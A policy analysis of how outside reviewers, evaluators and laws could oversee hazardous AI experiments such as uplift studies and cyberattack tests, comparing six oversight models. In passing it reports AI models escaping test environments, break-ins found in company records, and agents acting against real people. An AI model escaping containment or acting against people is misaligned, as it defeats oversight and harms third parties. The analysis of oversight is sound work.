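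METR's disclosure terms have improved quickly. In its 2025 pilot review, METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions on which its assessment would depend, but could not publish the answers. By November 2026, it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on them. Readers still have to take those findings on trust, but they now know which ones they are.

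Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that trust of this kind is enough. Cotra, who helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, argues that talk of auditors verifying safety claims is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. An auditor's verdict is therefore mostly private judgement, and a field cannot develop standards from judgements whose basis nobody else can see. This argument is persuasive for loss of control, where much of the evidence could be published without helping anyone do harm, but less so for biological uplift, where the details other scientists would need to check a result may be the dangerous part.

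Outside scrutiny can still help when the evidence stays confidential. Merely assembling records for METR led Anthropic's staff to the January cyber incident.

### What access an experiment reviewer would need

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what evaluators get into access to the model, information about it and time to work. With black-box access, an evaluator can prompt the model and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets an evaluator inspect everything inside the model and train it further.

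| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues believe the levels match three standards of "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice leaves vague. Evaluators have often been shortest on time. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, so four months inside OpenAI is a large improvement for Apollo. But an evaluator with more access could misuse a helpful-only model, just as a malicious employee could, and one who works for several companies could carry one company's secrets to another. The paper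 recommends precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts and rooms where auditors read documents on site.

These levels describe the access needed to test a model, but reviewing an experiment requires a different combination. To judge the ExploitGym run, a reviewer would have needed the network plan, the prompts, the monitoring arrangements and the rule for halting, but not access to the model's internals. None of the three levels combines comprehensive information with black-box access or less. This combination would also be safer to grant, because the reviewer never gets a dangerous model to use. Charnock and colleagues measure an evaluator's time in days before a model's release, whereas an experiment reviewer needs days before the run begins.

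METR's six-person team at Anthropic is the most likely to see a plan while an experiment is still being designed. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, so the team could easily hear about a cyber test at that stage. But the published terms don't require anyone to send METR a plan or wait for its opinion. Transluce can read safety cases, which may be the closest thing OpenAI has to experimental protocols, but its assignment is to judge alignment tests, and much of the other material it sees is transcripts of past runs. METR's work at OpenAI concerns a single training run, and SecureBio is reading a report.

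None of the published terms gives an assessor the power to stop a test. Transluce comes closest because it can appeal to the Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a launch, but appealing to a board committee is a slow way to stop a test that agents may finish overnight. No assessor has been assigned to protect the volunteers in an uplift study, so these arrangements add nothing to the ethics half of two-body review.

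Outside evaluators have already been of some use on security. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing its agents, and METR reports that this uncovered several new vulnerabilities. A review of documents alone would probably have missed them. Many experiments share the controls that were tested, so a fix could make all of those experiments safer without anyone having to approve each one.

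Evaluators also run their own hazardous experiments. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, outside groups tested its skill at offensive hacking and planning laboratory work. METR's agreement for the large training run also allows it to design elicitation experiments, under safety arrangements it must agree on with OpenAI. The company reviews the outsider's plan for those experiments, which reverses the usual roles.

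## Oversight models that have been proposed

AI companies can normally start a hazardous experiment without outside approval. Six models of oversight could change that, although most were designed for other things, such as publicly funded virology, university grants or the release of new AI systems. Two hypothetical experiments help show what each model would cover.

In the first experiment, an AI company pays a contract laboratory to run an eight-week uplift study. About 150 novices work with a harmless virus, half of them with help from a helpful-only model. In the second experiment, the company gives a helpful-only model to a contractor, which has it attack a mock corporate network over a weekend. Neither experiment uses federal money, and the company does not plan to release the version it is testing.

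### Dual-use rules for software and private companies

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)* proposes that Congress extend the federal rules on dual-use research to work done entirely on a computer and to private companies. If companies followed the same procedure as universities, each would set up an institutional review entity (IRE) and send its risk assessments to the national review body.

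A company that spends its own money has no federal grant to lose, so Congress would have to add another penalty, such as a fine. The Johns Hopkins briefing does not specify one.

Congress would also need a new test. The test in the 2026 policy is whether research might produce one of seven dangerous results with a biological agent, and a language model is not a biological agent. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend judging a model by what it can do, such as help make a virus spread more easily or escape immunity, rather than by whether it can deal with particular pathogens. A list of pathogens is easier to follow, but it goes out of date and can make people less alert to new dangers. Pannu and colleagues would start with capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic, because a toxin, or a germ that does not spread between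 people, harms a limited number of people. A test based on capabilities could also cover SecureBio's experiment in designing sequences that evade DNA screening.

Several of the same researchers had called for stronger oversight powers in 2024. *AI and biosecurity*, by Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, proposed that a federal agency examine the most advanced biology models before release, regardless of who funded them, and impose safety measures if necessary. The agency would examine models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations on very large amounts of biological data, and smaller models trained on especially sensitive data, such as data linking a virus's genes to its capacity for pandemic spread. Officials would set the thresholds for concern in advance and start from a presumption of openness.

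Such an agency would judge finished models, so it would order elicitation experiments more often than it would review them. Bloomfield and colleagues recognise that the tests could themselves be risky and suggest harmless substitutes, such as checking whether AI-controlled laboratory robots can make a benign pathogen.

Strict rules in one country may move the work to another. A company could send a computer-only experiment to a contractor abroad in minutes, but nobody can move a high-containment laboratory that quickly. Bloomfield and colleagues found that the leading work on biology models was concentrated in a few countries. In their data, 58% of 59 publications had an American author, as did 18 of the 20 models that used the most computing power. They want governments to harmonise their rules, but advise countries with the most advanced AI to prioritise effective evaluation over uniformity.

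Those figures date from 2024 and do not describe general-purpose AI. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, ranks 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. No American law can stop a foreign laboratory from training the refusals out of Kimi. But a law could bind an American company that hires a foreign laboratory to test the company's model, if the duty applies to the developer wherever the computers are.

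### Money and computing as leverage

No law requires AI researchers to go through Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, but a grant programme that works with it withholds their funding until the review is complete. Applicants write a short statement of the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and commit to ways of reducing them. After the programme has judged the scientific merit of the proposals, a panel of faculty members from several disciplines reads the statements and may ask for changes. The panel considers the social consequences that an IRB is supposed to leave aside.

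Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the review, published its first results in 2021. The panel considered 41 proposals in its first year, and dual use was among the problems it raised most often. All the researchers who answered a survey were willing to submit another project, and 58% felt the process had influenced the design of their research. The survey was small, so the true share could plausibly lie between 37% and 77%.

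Researchers' willingness to go through the review again is encouraging, given how much they complain about IRBs. But the answers came from people who had wanted a grant, there was no comparison group, and nobody planted a dangerous proposal to see whether the panel would notice it. The first year is therefore better evidence that researchers will tolerate such a review than that it prevents harm.

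Computing time could be used for oversight in the same way as grant money. A public computing centre or cloud provider could refuse to start a hazardous experiment until an outside reviewer had approved it. OpenAI's Control Room already works on this principle within one company. In an external version, someone other than the company's management would authorise each job.

However, the companies that run the most hazardous experiments don't need grants. They rent much of their computing, but often from suppliers that own shares in them or compete with them. A supplier that inspected experiments would also learn its customers' secrets. The leverage works better on the outsiders AI companies hire. Neither of the two invented experiments can begin until the developer hands over a helpful-only model. Developers could agree not to hand one over until an independent panel has approved the plan.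 They could still break that agreement, but the laboratory or contractor would know.

### A national board with a binding vote

The Risky Research Review Act would take the final decision on dangerous biology research away from the researchers and the agencies that fund them. Senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters introduced it in July 2024. It did not pass, and Paul reintroduced it in 2025.

The bill would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board as an independent federal agency. In the July 2024 version, the president appoints nine members with the Senate's consent, including five life scientists and two national-security experts from outside government. Members may serve up to two four-year terms. Nobody who has worked for the federal government in the previous three years may join, and the government's ethics office checks every nominee for conflicts of interest. The president can remove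 a member only for reasons such as neglect of duty or malfeasance, and must explain the removal to Congress.

A federal agency could not fund high-risk life-science research unless the board approved it. The broad definition of high-risk covers research that has a potential dual-use nature or could threaten public health, safety or national security. By contrast, the review body in the July 2026 policy only makes recommendations.

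The protection against removal may be weaker than it looks, because the Supreme Court has recently narrowed Congress's power to limit the president's control over officials. Still, neither a university nor a funding agency could dismiss a board member for refusing its project, and the threat of such a dismissal is the pressure that matters most when the board reviews a particular experiment.

The rules that make the board independent also make it hard to staff. Nominees must qualify for security clearances before the Senate considers them. The executive director must have spent three years away from federally supported high-risk research, and the staff may not take part in any federally funded research. These rules exclude many of the people who know dangerous virology best. A board for AI experiments would have even fewer candidates to choose from, since most people who have run large cyber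 evaluations on frontier models work for the developers or for organisations that depend on the developers for access to the models.

One national board needs far fewer experts than a separate committee at every company, and it could consult a specialist on a single case without giving them a vote. Governments can recruit people who build and run difficult cyber tests, as the UK's AI Security Institute has done.

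The bill covers only federally funded life science. Its definition of life science includes bioinformatics, so the board could review some biology done on computers, but it could not review a cyberattack test, even a federally funded one.

### An international body for containment

In October 2026, hundreds of scientists published an open letter about AI models that had broken out of their test environments. The news agency dpa-AFX counts 463 signatories from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They want every organisation that develops, deploys or tests models capable of cyberattacks to adopt strong containment immediately. They say containment should by default start with air-gapping, which means isolating the models from all outside networks.

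The signatories also want an international body, set up in consultation with governments and experts, to write standards for tests in which a model needs more access than an air gap allows. Organisations would have to report containment failures to this body, which would keep a register of them and eventually make the reports public.

These recommendations give the body no power to approve or stop an individual experiment, and they do not specify who would fund it. Even so, under a default rule, a team that wanted an internet connection would have to justify it against a written standard before a test, and an inspector could check the wiring without first deciding how dangerous the model was. AISI, which left a connection open in July for realism, would have had to defend that choice to someone else. In Anthropic's cyber tests, where the connection was open by mistake, a standard would have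 helped only if it required someone to test the isolation.

The register might also help companies discover other incidents sooner. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure in July, and its first search found break-ins going back to April. Meta and Google reported hacking incidents even later.

A register of containment failures would also show ways to escape containment. People from many countries would hold details of weaknesses in the leading companies' systems, and some of their governments would want those details. Security researchers partly solve this problem by usually reporting a software flaw privately and publishing it once the supplier has had time to fix it. The letter's signatories likewise ask only for eventual publication.

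Companies raise a similar objection to outside audits in general. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint that audits and data sharing could put trade secrets at risk. But a reviewer of a cyber test does not need the model's weights, which are the most valuable secret.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures. Containment standards are a remedy for engineering failures, so his argument gives little reason to reject them. Persuading governments to create the body may be harder. A few days before the letter appeared, Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, said its AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

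### Amodei's outline for a law

Dario Amodei published an outline for American legislation on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable and argues for slowing down instead. The outline has five principles, which InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report, and Hot Air both describe:

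- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they release it. They would publicly disclose serious incidents and show sensitive material to evaluators or regulators.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
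- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, either from the government or from licensed private organisations.
- A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
- An agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them, and could block a model that passed a threshold without those safeguards.

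Amodei's proposed stop power is broader than the one in the Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if that development presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Amodei would let an agency act earlier. Under the bill itself, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), licensed outside organisations would assess a very large developer's safety framework, governance and risk monitoring, but not its individual experiments.

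OpenAI has proposed a weaker form of oversight. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would have to evaluate each model before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore ensure evaluation before release only if CAISI had enough staff to meet its deadlines.

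Amodei's outline would also increase the number of hazardous experiments. Compulsory testing in biology and cybersecurity means more helpful-only models available to more people, and none of the five principles requires approval before a test. Giving the work to a government agency does not solve this, since AISI is a government body and its agents acted against real people. An embedded evaluator might hear of a risky plan, and a risk assessment for internal use might describe how the company intends to test the model. Congress could close the gap by requiring that assessment to cover the elicitation experiments.

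Ensuring the quality of the assessments is also difficult. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports the idea but doubts that anyone can write requirements for a risk report that a determined company could not game. thezvi notes that Anthropic has already written one safety document to satisfy California's law, in addition to the policy it actually follows.

Critics on the right think the plan would benefit Anthropic. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can absorb compliance costs and influence common standards more easily than new competitors. Hot Air adds that the outside auditors come from a small group with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. It also relays a claim that draft legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress would cover models trained with 10^25 operations, about 1% of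 what today's frontier models use. The threshold in California's law is 10^26 operations.

If the claim about the threshold is accurate, Congress can fix the problem by raising the threshold. The complaint about auditors is harder to answer, given the social ties that METR discloses. Anthropic proposed a partial remedy in June 2026. The Decoder reports that the proposal would require each developer to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to the company, and that a rating and assignment system would prevent companies from shopping for the most lenient one. Under Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the evaluator would publish a review of the company's evaluations and risk reports.

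An assignment system needs enough evaluators to assign. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* favours a market of licensed private auditors who enforce government-defined outcomes. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch, since there are only about five frontier companies. The second argument seems stronger for reviewing experiments, because a few public reviewers could cover five companies and would not have to compete for contracts.

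Penalties also affect whether a large company would obey. The Frontier Act sets a civil penalty of $1 million per violation, the Washington Examiner reports. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could treat that as a fee. Anthropic's June proposal would tie penalties to global annual revenue and raise them for repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026).

Other critics consider Amodei's plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Congress may take up some version of these ideas in 2027, since Democrats will control both chambers from January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects resistance from the White House.

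### Licensing without a licensing law

The US government has already held back new AI models without any of these laws. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order told the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, and then a framework through which developers could voluntarily submit unreleased models. The order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without statutory authority.

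Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which forced the company to withdraw both from the public. The controls ended on 30 June, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

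Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, concludes that these steps together amount to licensing. His October follow-up, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), points out that the administration has not published the framework, so outsiders do not know which models it covers or who has access to it. In June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had described the system as involuntary preapproval.

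A developer submits a model, the executive branch judges it by a secret test, and the government's power rests on export controls and the fear of them. Conner's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, published by the Cato Institute, objects that no published rule specifies which agency judges a company's compliance or when a company has failed. Conner worries that a president could favour a political ally or punish a critic. The worry has some basis, because the Defense Department was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, though Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Conner proposes a statute that would allow temporary restrictions but require disclosure and give companies access to the courts.

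The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes the government benchmark that came from the order as a foundation for a workable mandatory system, since any such system has to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

Delay matters especially in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use the same tools. If a review holds up a test that would have found a serious flaw, attackers may find it first. Companies including Cisco, IBM and SAP warned of a "limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" in an open letter reported by DW. The government's interventions in the summer were fairly short, at 18 days for Anthropic and 12 for OpenAI's wider release. A 90-day review, like that for dangerous biology, would be much too slow for a cyber test that takes a weekend.

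A cyber reviewer could instead inspect and approve a test environment once, then let the company reuse it for similar tests. A new environment or a much stronger model would require another inspection. Skipping review can also cause delays, such as OpenAI's 11-day halt after the September escape.

### The two experiments under each model

| Oversight model | Laboratory uplift study | Contractor's cyberattack test |
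|---|---|---|
| Wider dual-use rules | Review only if the new test covers the novices' skills or the model's advice, because the virus is harmless | No review, because no biology is involved |
| Conditions on money, computing or model access | Review only if a funder or supplier insists on it | The same |
| National board | No review without federal money | No review |
| International containment body | No review | Air gap by default, and a report if the model escapes |
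| Amodei's outline | Assessment of the model before internal use, but no approval of the study | The same, though an agency could block the model |
| US government testing in 2026 | No review | No review beforehand |

Of the proposals, only the open letter deals directly with how the contractor sets up the cyber test. Its standards would apply to any organisation that tests such a model, including a contractor. The duties Amodei proposes fall on frontier companies, so a law based on the outline would have to specify whether they also apply to a contractor that receives a model.

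No proposal is certain to cover the laboratory study. If the study had a federal grant, the Risky Research Review Act might well cover it. The bill's definition of dual use includes knowledge that someone could misapply with only minor changes, which could describe skill in producing a harmless virus.

None of the six oversight models gives the volunteers new protection. Even Stanford's panel leaves their protection to the IRB, which a company may not have to consult if it pays for its own study. A short law could close this gap. Maryland already requires research on people in the state to follow the federal rules, whoever pays for it. (Some writers use "IRB for AI experiments" for a different aim, protecting AI systems as possible subjects.)

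| Oversight model | Who appoints the reviewers | Who pays | Timing | Stop power | Publication | Harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider dual-use rules | The institution, and federal agencies for the national body | Not settled for companies | Before the experiment | Loss of federal money; no penalty chosen for companies without it | Yearly report by the national body | Misuse of biology, dangerous pathogens |
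| Stanford's review | The university | The university | Before the grant is paid | Can hold back the grant | Overall results | Harm to society, including misuse |
| National board | The president, with the Senate's consent | Taxpayers | Before a federal award | Binding refusal of federal money | Records open to congressional committees | Threats from biology to health, safety and national security |
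| International containment body | Not settled | Not settled | Standards before a test, reports after a failure | None proposed | Incident reports, eventually | Damage by models that escape |
| Amodei's outline | The government, or organisations it licenses | Governments and industry, in Anthropic's June proposal | Before training, internal use and release | Can block training, use or release | Serious incidents | Biology, cyberattacks, loss of control, other national-security risks |
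| US government testing in 2026 | The executive branch | Taxpayers | Before release | Export controls and informal pressure | Framework not public | Mainly cyberattacks |

The reviewers who would read plans for individual experiments can mostly only withhold funding, while the authorities that could stop a company from spending its own money would review models rather than experiment plans. Stopping the contractor's test on a Friday afternoon would require both plan review and the power to stop self-funded work. Congress could combine the two by requiring companies to submit their most hazardous experiments in advance to the agency that holds Amodei's blocking power. The agency would judge cyber experiments by the open letter's containment standards and would need staff on duty at weekends.
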